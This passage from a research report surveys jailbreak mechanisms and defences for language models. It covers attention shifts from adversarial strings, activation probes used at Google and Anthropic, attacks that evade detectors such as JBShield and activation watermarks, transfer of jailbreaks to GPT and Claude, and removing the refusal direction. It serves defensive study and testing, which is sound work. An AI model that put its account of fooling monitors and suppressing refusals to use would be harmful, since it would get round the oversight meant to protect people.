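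The suppression experiment shrinks the strongest contributions after the model has computed the attention weights, so it doesn't return the lost attention to the request. Attack success still fell sharply, which suggests that the content of the added text matters in its own right. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the model rescales its activations afterwards, which could increase the request's relative influence.

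A simple competition for attention fits the evidence from outside GCG less well. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026) examined injections in student answers that a model was grading. Several protective instructions all reduced attention to the injected text, but some worked much better than others, and those that received more attention were not reliably more effective. In AgentDojo, many heads moved in the opposite direction. There is little reason yet to treat the attention shift in these cases as a cause rather than a correlate.

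Whether the attention shift causes an attack to succeed or merely accompanies it matters differently to attackers and defenders. A detector can use a shift that merely accompanies attacks, but only until attackers learn to produce the attack without it. If the attack needs the shift, attackers can't avoid detection without giving up the attack, and publishing how the detector works does the defender much less harm. Interventions such as suppressing or sharpening attention help only if they act on a cause of the attack's success. The same is true of an attention term in the attacker's objective, which also helps only if the ordinary search wasn't already producing the shift.

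### Separating attention from content

An attention head multiplies its attention weights by the content of the tokens it attends to, and researchers can swap the two separately. They could take a failed and a successful GCG string of the same length, attach each to the same request, and run the model with the attention weights from one and the content from the other. If the successful string's attention weights alone turn a refusal into compliance, the shift in attention is enough to produce the effect. If its content produces the change instead, the shift mostly serves to deliver that content. Researchers would have to do the swap layer by layer, because content in later layers already reflects attention in earlier ones.

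Researchers could test whether jailbreaks have to shift attention away from the request by running a well-funded search for ones that succeed while the request keeps its usual share of attention. If they found many, it would mean that attention-based detectors depend on attackers not trying to evade them. If strong searches kept failing, on several models and with several kinds of attack, defenders would have much better grounds for relying on the signal. The search should start with larger models, because Ben-Tov and colleagues studied models with at most 8 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues studied models with at most 9 billion.

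Tests of suppression and sharpening also need a control that disturbs attention at random by the same amount. A jailbreak string comes from a long search and may be fragile, in which case almost any disturbance would break it. If random changes stopped nearly as many attacks, little of the defence's effect would come from targeting the mechanism, and a new search against the disturbed model might soon find working strings.

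## Probes as safeguards when attackers know of them

Attention-based detectors are still mostly research projects, but developers already use probes on commercial models. Google screens requests to its Gemini models with probes, and in December 2025 Anthropic ran one on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies have published how their probes work, so an attacker can know the design in some detail. How much that helps depends on what else the attacker can obtain.

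### Why developers use probes

A provider can check every exchange with a second language model, but this roughly doubles the computation if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations that the main model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

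Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because security professionals send very similar requests for legitimate reasons. The training data included no very long inputs, but the tests covered several kinds of text, including prompts near the maximum length that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also gave the task to ordinary language models. The table compares a simple probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the more elaborate probe they selected and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

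| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long inputs | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed: attacks built up over a conversation | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed: publicly known jailbreaks | 70% | 2% | 9% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| Wrongly flagged: harmless security questions | 11% | 7% | 14% |
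| Wrongly flagged: ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Kramár and colleagues combined these errors into one measure, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the selected probe's error was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The margins of error are wide, so the probe and Flash may be about equally good. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

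The averaging probe failed on long inputs because harmless tokens diluted the score. If 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average in a 40-token message is +2, which looks harmful. In a 10,000-token message it is about −0.99, which looks harmless. The selected probe scores stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the result. However, a long text offers many chances for one stretch to score high by accident. One variant the researchers tried flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

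Technical vocabulary causes similar false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that probes that read a conversation as it unfolds often react to a few alarming words in a legitimate discussion of biology or chemistry. They trained probes to flag a conversation only when several stretches of text score high at once. At a 1% false alarm rate, these probes caught about 36% more of the harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes did.

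Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem at commercial scale. If a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, a probe that catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. Developers don't have to rely on the probe alone, however. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a combined system used Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain, about 8% of the time, and made fewer errors than either did alone, though again the margins of error were wide.

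None of these figures comes from testing the probe against an attacker who was trying to evade it. Even for the stories, a language model rewrote each request once and did not revise it in response to the probe's score, yet the selected probe missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attackers.

### What Anthropic's red-teamers found

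Anthropic's system also has two stages. A probe reads the activations from all of Claude's layers during every exchange. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, whose score the system combined with the probe's. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computing, compared with 23.7% for the company's first such system.

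Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to break the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one strategy that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and none that got answers to all eight.

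That is a good result, but it is weak evidence of how much the probe contributed. An earlier two-stage system, which used a small language model instead of a probe, had 5 such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two, so finding one in the new system is not evidence that it is more secure. It does suggest that replacing the small model with a probe, which cut computation by a factor of eight, did not make the system much weaker.

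The bounty programme may also miss the most capable attackers. For the earlier two-stage system, no participant found a strategy that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The red-teamers could also only send text to Claude, so they couldn't run a search against the probe's score. When Anthropic first described classifiers that reuse activations, in 2025, it cautioned that adaptive red-teaming should come before anyone trusted the performance figures.

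### Are activations harder to manipulate than text?

Anthropic argues that probes, besides needing little compute, are useful because attackers can trick Claude's final output but find it "much harder to manipulate its internal representations".

Some evidence suggests that probes can still work when attackers disguise their text. He and colleagues tested probes on models trained to converse in ciphers. Probes developed on the original models, before the cipher training, still separated harmful from harmless exchanges with an AUROC of up to 0.99. The model has to interpret a request before it can help, and this leaves traces in its activations whatever the text looks like.

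Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate classifiers. An attack that gets past one is therefore less likely to get past the other than it would be with two classifiers. But this finding is based on about 7,000 exchanges that red-teamers had produced earlier, while attacking other systems. None of them were trying to defeat the probe and the classifier at once.

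The claim is much weaker for attackers who target the activations themselves. In research settings, attackers with white-box access have evaded monitors that read activations.

### A detector broken and rebuilt

The most useful evidence on informed attackers comes from open models, where researchers can give the attacker full access. The detector JBShield reads two internal signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for an attack adapted to it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a different attack with full knowledge of the detector. Up to 53% of the strings this attack produced for Llama 3 8B got harmful answers without being flagged.

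Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector, which measures how closely a request's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 readings. It checks whether these readings look like those of ordinary requests, harmful or harmless. The model can refuse an ordinary harmful request by itself, so the detector only needs to catch requests that someone has tampered with.

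The comparison uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a reading is relative to its normal variation. If a reading is usually 0.30, then 0.45 is three units away when the usual variation is 0.05, but only one unit away when it is 0.15. The calculation also accounts for readings that tend to rise and fall together. The detector flags a request that is far from both the harmless and the harmful group, with a threshold intended to flag 5% of ordinary requests.

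| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Detected by JBShield | Detected by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request | 77% | 58% |
| Six other standard attacks | 91–100% | 96–100% |

JBShield has an advantage on the standard attacks because its developers calibrate it separately with examples of each one. The replacement needs no examples of jailbreaks.

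Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector with complete knowledge of it, including its threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, well below the earlier 53%, and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

Even so, 7% probably underestimates what an informed attacker could achieve. The searches were variants of GCG, a weak attack on this model. The detector also missed 42% of PAIR's fluent rewrites, which weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about the detector can also start from fluent text, and Derya and Sunar didn't test that combination.

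Their explanation for the low success rate is also uncertain. They argue that text which suppresses refusal can't also produce readings like those of harmless requests. But in their measurements, the original attack had moved the readings partway from the harmful range to the harmless one. A stronger search might move them further. If so, the 7% success rate reflects the limits of the search more than any basic conflict between the attacker's two aims.

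The detector caught all of the attacks designed against JBShield with false alarms at 5%, and 81% of them with false alarms at 1%. Refusing 5% of requests would be intolerable, but Anthropic's probe passes close to that share to its second stage.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, tried to avoid the problem with a probe that reads activations from the first few tokens of the model's response instead of from the request. The paper originally reported strong results on simple attacks and 65% detection of variants designed with the probe in mind. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code meant the experimental results were not supported, so the 65% figure is not evidence for or against the probe.

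Mitra's theoretical argument is independent of the experiments. If a safeguard intervenes only when the activations at one layer stop resembling those of harmless requests, it can't catch an attack whose activations at that layer do resemble them. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker can find such an input, which is what a developer needs to know. The argument does give a reason to read several layers, as Anthropic's probe and the rebuilt detector do, because an attacker then has to imitate harmless activations at all of those layers at once.

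### A secret key and a secret design

If an attacker who knows everything about a safeguard can usually get past it, a provider might try to keep part of it secret. Cryptographers have long had a rule for this, Kerckhoffs's principle, which in its modern form is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.

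The principle rests on some secrets being harder to keep and replace than others. A key is short, few people need to know it, and its owner can easily change it after a leak. Everyone who builds or maintains a system has to know something of its design, and changing the design means building a new system. Keeping the design secret also means losing outsiders' help in finding flaws. Whether researchers should withhold findings is a separate question, since they don't control the systems that use those findings.

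An ordinary probe has no key in this sense. The provider can keep its weights private, but this protects very little, because the training data and the model largely determine them. An attacker who trains a probe for the same property on the same model is likely to get a similar one.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, tested an attacker on Qwen 2.5 7B who never saw the deployed probe but practised on an independently trained one. The deployed probe missed 93% of the harmful responses this attack produced, compared with 75% when the attacker ignored the probe. These figures come from one small model and one attack, but they are what one would expect if two probes for the same property learn nearly the same thing.

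Outsiders can't read the activations of closed models such as Claude and Gemini, so they can't train a probe on them directly. Unless an open model can stand in for the closed one, the secrecy of the whole model protects its probes. The model resembles a cryptographic key in that an attacker can know the rest of the design without having it. But it is awkward to manage as a key because it is enormous, every server that runs it needs a copy, and replacing it after a theft would mean training a new model.

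### Giving a probe a key

Aremu and colleagues designed activation watermarking to make a monitor depend on a secret key. The provider uses a secret number as the key to pick a random direction in the model's activations, rather than looking for one the model already uses, as providers normally do. Fine-tuning then trains the model to push its activations along that direction while it writes something that breaks the provider's policy, and the opposite way otherwise. The training also penalises changes to the model's output, so its answers stay much the same.

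The detector then computes the cosine of the angle between the activations and the secret direction. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The detector averages the cosine over the response, giving more weight to later tokens because harmful content tends to become more explicit as an answer goes on. It raises an alert if the average exceeds a threshold.

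Random directions work as keys because the model's activation space has so many dimensions, 3,584 in this case. Two random directions in that space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013, so they are typically within one degree of a right angle. An attacker can follow the published recipe to create a watermarked model with another key, but will learn almost nothing about the provider's direction from the new one.

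Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker who has the original model, knows the method and how the provider chooses keys, has unlimited computing power, and can send the watermarked model any number of requests. The attacker doesn't have the key or the fine-tuned weights, and gets no sign of whether the detector has raised an alert.

The researchers compared the watermark with an ordinary probe and two guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They ran AutoDAN twice against each monitor, once ignoring the monitor and once tuning the attack against a substitute for it. The substitute was another guard model, another probe, or a watermark with the wrong key. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each monitor missed at a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives the higher of the two figures.

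| Monitor | Attacker ignores it | Attacker practises on a substitute | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

Practising helped attackers evade the ordinary probe but not the watermark, which is what a key is meant to achieve. Aremu and colleagues emphasise that the watermark more than halved evasion, from at least 79% to 37%. This overstates its advantage, because an attacker who knows about the watermark also knows that practising doesn't help, and can use the standard attack, which evades it 68% of the time. It is fairer to compare that 68% with the 88% to 93% evasion rates for the other monitors. The watermark is still better, but it misses about two-thirds of harmful responses.

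Practising on the wrong key made the attacker worse off, which is odd because it should at worst have had no effect. The two versions of the attack probably produced different mixtures of harmful responses, some easier to detect than others. If so, that difference, rather than the key, explains part of the fall from 68% to 37%.

The protection also depended on the pair of keys. Responses that evaded one key evaded another 24% to 59% of the time. Aremu and colleagues suspect that some responses produce only a weak signal under any key. That would be a design flaw that changing the key wouldn't fix.

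In another test, the attacker could practise on four keys at once. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 also evaded a fifth key, about the same rate as after practising on one key. Practising on more keys therefore didn't seem to help, although with 16 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 18% to 61%.

### When the key leaks

The assumption that the attacker never learns the detector's result limits where a provider can use the watermark. This assumption is realistic if the provider only records alerts and reviews them later. A safeguard that blocks harmful answers, as Anthropic's does, reveals its result every time it blocks one. Suspending accounts also reveals the result, but more slowly. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector.

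Text watermarks face a similar problem. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes one that makes a model favour words from certain lists. Anyone can work out which list applies to a sentence, because the grammar of the previous sentence determines it. Only the lists' contents are secret, and they come from a single secret seed. A forger has to learn the lists from watermarked text, so every text the provider releases reveals a little about them. The activation watermark leaks less as long as the provider keeps both the activations and the alerts private.

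The method would probably stop working if the fine-tuned weights were released. Training writes the secret direction into the model, so anyone able to study the published model's activations could find that direction. The method therefore suits a company that hosts a modified version of an open model rather than a developer who releases one.

Changing the key is also harder than in cryptography. Fine-tuning this 7-billion-parameter model took only about four hours on one graphics processor, but each new key produces a slightly different model that the provider has to test again. Watermarking lowered average scores on seven standard benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming, though one score rose slightly. A provider of a much larger model might be willing to change keys every few months, but probably not every day.

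### Measuring what each secret is worth

These studies differ in their models, attacks and false-alarm rates, so their numbers don't measure how much protection comes from keeping any particular thing secret. A better experiment would hold these fixed and change only what the attacker knows or can use. One group of attackers would know nothing about the safeguard, and another would have its published design. Others could also practise on a substitute, see the real detector's verdicts, or use the detector itself. If having the design alone barely raises the success rate, keeping it secret adds little protection. If attackers with the real detector do much better than those with a substitute, the detector's weights or key are worth protecting.

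The experiment should let attackers who know more use anything that worked for those who know less. Otherwise, knowing more can appear to make attacks less successful, as it does in the watermark results. The experiment should also count successes out of all requests attempted. Aremu and colleagues' main figures count only the harmful responses an attack produced, so they don't show how often it produced none. Their attack on four keys succeeded in 6 of 16 harmful responses, which is 6 of 1,000 requests.

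The most useful measure of a keyed safeguard may be how many requests attackers need before they do as well as someone who has the key. Researchers could test this by letting attackers see which answers the provider blocks. If attackers need millions of requests, the provider could change keys long before they succeed, but if they need only a few hundred, the key offers little protection to any service that blocks answers.

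The searches should include fluent rewriting as well as GCG-style strings, because the rebuilt detector handled fluent text worst. They should also test probes at the low false-alarm rates that commercial services need. Open models are enough for most of this work, but only the developers of Claude and Gemini can give a test team the weights, activations and probes needed to judge the safeguards on those models. The developers could publish the attacks' success rates without publishing the attacks.

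## Whether findings on open models carry over to closed ones

Outsiders can't read the activations of Claude or Gemini, so an attacker can't compute either model's refusal direction or train a probe on it. They can study an open model instead and hope that the results carry over. This hope is reasonable because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse similar requests, so the models may represent harm and refusal in similar ways. If they do, text that suppresses refusal in one model might suppress it in another.

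### The argument from shared representations

The best support for this argument comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They tested 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured how similar two models were by checking, across 10,000 harmless prompts, how often prompts with similar activations in one model also had similar activations in the other. A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on the other well when the two were highly similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

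Angell and colleagues then trained Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B's answers to harmless instructions, to make the two models more alike. This raised the pair's similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and jailbreaks developed on the retrained Qwen worked better on Gemma. An attacker could try the same with a closed model, since harmless answers are easy to collect and asking for them arouses no suspicion. But all the targets in this study were open models, and imitation may have changed more than the representations. The retrained Qwen could also have picked up Gemma's phrasing, for example.

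The argument is weaker for models from different families. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured whether GCG strings transferred more often between models with more similar representations. Within a family they did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Angell and colleagues, who pooled pairs from the same family with pairs from different families and used a broad collection of jailbreaks rather than GCG strings alone. But most closed models don't belong to the same family as the open model an attacker would practise on, so the cross-family figure is more relevant.

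### Structures, directions and inputs

Saying that a finding carries over to other models can mean three things. The first is that they have the same kind of structure. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 of their models, but they had to compute a new one for each. The second, a stronger claim, is that one model's direction can be converted into another's. The third is that text which jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks another without any changes. Only the third directly threatens a closed model, because attackers can send it nothing but text.

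The two-dimensional example from the start of the report shows why a direction needs converting between models. The refusal direction was (0.8, 0.6), and request E, at (4, 4), had a projection of 5.6. Suppose a second model holds the same information, but with all its activations rotated by a quarter turn, so that E is at (−4, 4). The old direction now gives a projection of −0.8, which makes the request look harmless. Rotating the direction by the same quarter turn gives (−0.6, 0.8), and the projection is 5.6 again.

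Text can be used on another model without conversion, because each model computes its own activations from it. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports a similar difference between inputs and activations in image classifiers. Altered pictures often fooled networks other than the one they were made for, but alterations made directly to one network's activations hardly ever worked in another.

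### Converting a refusal direction

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) converted refusal directions between models with very different designs. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention and instead passes information along the text in a running state. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon-Mamba on the same harmful and harmless prompts, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to Llama's refusal direction. Then they removed the rotated direction from Falcon-Mamba. They did the same with RWKV-6, which also lacks attention, and with Zamba2, which combines attention with a running state.

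| Target model | Attack success, unmodified | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, non-attention part | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention part | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the converted refusal direction worked as well as removing the model's own, which had a success rate of 41.5%. The conversion used a rotation, which can only turn the whole space, so it couldn't have created a refusal direction that wasn't already there. When Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, a converted harm probe did worse than chance. The evidence is weaker for RWKV-6 because removing a random direction also jailbroke that model on a third of requests.

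This is good evidence that some models represent refusal in much the same way, but finding the rotation requires activations from both models. As Bosco and Srinivasan point out, an attacker who can only query a model doesn't have its activations. The attackers who gain most are people removing refusals from open models with unusual designs, for which few tools exist. Developers gain too. When only a few labelled examples were available for Falcon-Mamba, a harm detector converted from Llama caught 74% of harmful prompts of a kind missing from those examples, while one trained on the examples alone caught 63%. Both had a 5% false alarm rate.

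### Transfer to older closed models

*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that an internal signal can help against closed models. They searched for adversarial text on Llama 3, using an objective that rewarded a compliant answer and penalised activations along the refusal direction. They found one adversarial text for each of 50 harmful requests, kept the one that worked on the most requests, and sent it to closed models once with each of 50 new requests. The table compares the attacks with and without the new objective.

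| Search on Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with the new objective | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with the new objective | 90% | 52% | 76% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, was also vulnerable. AutoDAN succeeded on 28% of requests without the new objective and 66% with it. On a different set of requests with a different judge, the best attack's success rate fell to 56% on GPT-4o and 26% on GPT-4.

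The improvement on GPT-4 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it may not all come from the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues also replaced the stock compliant opening with an answer Llama gave after they ablated its refusal direction, and this change alone helped on Llama. Each figure also comes from a single piece of text. With only 50 requests, the 76% on GPT-4o could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 86%, even before allowing for chance in the search. Plain AutoDAN, which uses no internal signal, already got harmful answers from GPT-4o more than half the time.

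Ben-Tov and Sharif later added a refusal term to an output-based search and saw no consistent gain, but they measured success only on the model they had searched on. The term may help more with transfer to other models than with success on the original one. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) partly support this idea in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They made 10,000 GCG strings for each of four open models and measured how far each string pushed the activations away from refusal. In all four models, strings that pushed harder worked on more requests. The size of the push also predicted which strings from Llama 3.2 1B would work on Qwen 2.5 3B, with each increase of one standard deviation multiplying the odds of success by nearly four.

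In the opposite direction, from Qwen to Llama, so few strings worked that Ball and colleagues found no significant predictors. Strings from the model that was harder to jailbreak transferred better to the easier one than the reverse, which is a disadvantage for an attacker whose target is better defended than any open model. Rewarding the push during the search also helped only a little. On Llama, the best setting raised the share of successful string-request combinations from 1.4% to 2.1%, and stronger settings made the attack less successful than it was without the reward.

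*Refusal Before Decoding* reports that attacks guided by a probe transferred between open models at least as well as AutoDAN's in several cases, which is consistent with a modest benefit from the probe.

### Newer measurements

The models in Huang and colleagues' study are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated their attack on recent ones. Tests of other transferred attacks mostly give much lower figures.

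Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried five attacks developed on open models, allowing 15 attempts per request. Repeating the plain request worked 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. Four of the five attacks worked between 8% and 16% of the time on GPT-4o and no more than 5% on Claude. The fifth worked 9% of the time on GPT-4o but 44% on Claude, so an attack that rarely works on one closed model may work better on another. The most successful attack in the study used ready-made templates to disguise the request. With 36 attempts, it worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude, so an attacker who has those templates has little reason to study an open model's activations.

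GCG strings seem to transfer especially badly to newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took strings that made Qwen3 4B obey hidden instructions and tested them on other models. They worked 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable, at up to 7.7%. Even small changes to a model can stop a string from working. In *Snare* (2026), strings that worked well on three base models never worked on the same models with a small trained adapter added.

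Attacks written in ordinary language appear to transfer better to closed models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports a 19% success rate on GPT-5 for an attack that preserves the meaning of a request rather than relying on particular tokens, while every earlier attack the paper tested scored zero. On GPT-4.1, the same attack reached 47%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) replayed 40 conversations that had jailbroken OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B. Their average success rate on two Claude models was at most about 16%.

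High transfer rates in recent papers often come from tests on old models, so they are weak evidence about the models companies now sell. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SALSA* (November 2026) reports at least 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its only other closed target is GPT-4o.

### Training a model to be different

If shared representations cause transfer, a developer could protect a model by making its representations unusual. AnchorRep, a defence by Wertheizer and colleagues, is based on this idea. The developer chooses another model as an "anchor" and trains a small adapter so that the defended model no longer arranges harmful requests in its activations the way the anchor does. The training also moves harmful requests towards refusal and keeps ordinary answers mostly unchanged. It needs only 30 harmful prompts, no examples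 of jailbreaks, and at most half an hour on one graphics processor.

Wertheizer and colleagues defended five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each with 2,000 GCG strings from 20 models. At most 1.1% of the strings worked on any defended model. The largest improvement was on Mistral 7B, where 36% of the strings had worked before the defense. Ordinary answers stayed coherent. On the main test of harmless requests that sound risky, refusals rose by at most about six percentage points, but on a second such test, the defended Vicuna's refusals rose by about 13 points.

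The defence seems to work against these strings, but probably not for the reason its designers give. When they trained Mistral without the term that pushes it away from the anchor, the other training terms were enough to stop all the transferred strings, although the model also refused 32 percentage points more of the harmless requests that sound risky. A weak push made this over-refusal worse, a strong push damaged ordinary answers, and only a carefully chosen strength avoided both. The negative correlation across families is also evidence against the designers' explanation. A defence based on that explanation should help most where similar models share attacks, but anchors from other families gave the best protection.

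The comparison with undefended models is also somewhat uneven. The defended models often gave fluent but useless answers, such as instructions for a fictional device. Wertheizer and colleagues read the defended models' apparent jailbreaks and rejected these, but they don't describe doing the same for the undefended models. On Llama 3, an older defence called RMU worked equally well against transferred strings with almost no downside, though it failed on Mistral.

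Attacks that reword the request are a more serious weakness for a closed service, because they need only queries. TAP, one such attack, still succeeded on 42% of requests to the defended Llama 3, down from 50% without the defense. Attacks that directly alter the model's numerical inputs still had success rates of 40% to 88% on the two largest models, but customers of a closed service can't alter those inputs.

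### The product around the model

A jailbreak that works on a closed model may still fail against the product. Providers can screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user, as Anthropic and Google do with probes, and can suspend suspicious accounts. Huang and colleagues had some of their prompts to OpenAI's o1 models rejected, probably by an input filter. Luo and Han tested 15 such defences and found no single best one, but found that well-chosen combinations blocked many attacks with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers.

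Account monitoring also limits how often an attacker can try. In Huang and colleagues' tests on o1-mini, the best single piece of added text succeeded on 54% of requests, but at least one of the 50 pieces tested succeeded on 88%. Someone who sends the same harmful request 50 times with different additions is easy to notice, unless they spread the attempts over many accounts. Research accounts rarely face this limit, so published rates for repeated attempts may overstate what an ordinary customer could achieve.

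### A test on current models

The most useful experiment would run the equal-budget comparison of objectives proposed earlier on open models, then try the resulting texts on current closed ones. Researchers should send many texts from each search, not only the best one, and compare them with plain requests and ready-made templates given the same number of attempts. If the internal signal does not improve transfer, publishing it does little harm to closed models, however well it works on open ones.

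How well attacks transfer also depends on the choice of open model. Google makes both the open Gemma and the closed Gemini, and OpenAI has released gpt-oss alongside its closed models. If attacks transfer between a developer's own models as well as they do within the Qwen family, a company that publishes an open model may be giving attackers a good practice target for its closed one. Researchers could also retrain an open model on a closed model's harmless answers, as Angell and colleagues did between open models, and see whether more jailbreaks transfer.

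Developers of closed models would have to run the remaining tests. They could run the same texts with their filters off and then on, to separate the model's own resistance from the protection the filters add. They could also compute a refusal direction inside the closed model and measure how far each text moves the activations along it. If texts that suppress refusal in the open model leave it intact in the closed one, the two models don't share the weakness, even if they represent refusal in a similar way. If the texts suppress refusal in both models and only the filters block the attacks, findings on open models matter much more than the low transfer rates suggest.

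## Defences trained on the same signals

Attackers can study a model's refusal direction only after training is finished. Before then, the developer can train the model to refuse even when that direction is missing. This training changes what refusal depends on, whereas probes and attention suppression guard a finished model. Because the protection is in the weights, it could also help open-weight models, whose users can leave out any external safeguard.

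A lasting defence would have to withstand attackers who recompute the direction on the hardened model and attackers who train the model further. Several studies have tested defences against recomputing the direction, but hardly any have tested them against further training.

### Simulating the loss of the direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, found that in three open models, four very different kinds of jailbreak all pushed activations away from refusal along roughly the same direction. When they reset the projection onto that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, nearly all the jailbreaks stopped working. Removing the direction therefore imitates many jailbreaks at once with little computation, and a developer can train against it without having to find any of them.

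Their method, known as ReFAT, works like this:

1. Compute the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. Give the model harmful requests and, about half the time, remove the direction from its activations in most layers.
3. Adjust the weights to make a refusal more likely while the direction is missing.
4. Train on helpful answers to harmless requests too, without removing anything, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
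5. Compute the direction again every four training steps, because training moves it.

For a harmful request with the direction removed, training minimises

L = −log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed)

This has the same form as GCG's objective, but with a refusal in place of the compliant opening. The model can lower L only by recognising harm from other information in its activations. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

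The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3 8B and the number of forward and backward passes each training step needs. CAT and LAT are adversarial training methods that search for small numerical changes that make the model comply, CAT in the input and LAT in the activations, and train the model to refuse anyway. Neither method relies on any finding about refusal.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Refusal direction removed | Forward / backward passes |
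|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 27% | 30% | 53% | none |
| Ordinary refusal training | 28% | 29% | 51% | 1 / 1 |
| CAT | 12% | 16% | 37% | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9% | 21% | 45% | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 13% | 12% | 10% | 1.5 / 1 |

Ordinary refusal training on the same examples as ReFAT achieved almost nothing, so the gain came from simulating the loss of the refusal direction. The hardened model complied with 97.6% of harmless requests that sound risky, about the same as before. Some GCG strings still worked, often by making the model answer in Italian or in heavy slang. Yu and colleagues computed the direction from ordinary English requests and suggest using more varied ones.

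The paper doesn't specify whether the attack in the fourth column used the original model's direction or one recomputed on the hardened model. Later results show that the choice can make an enormous difference.

### Old and new directions

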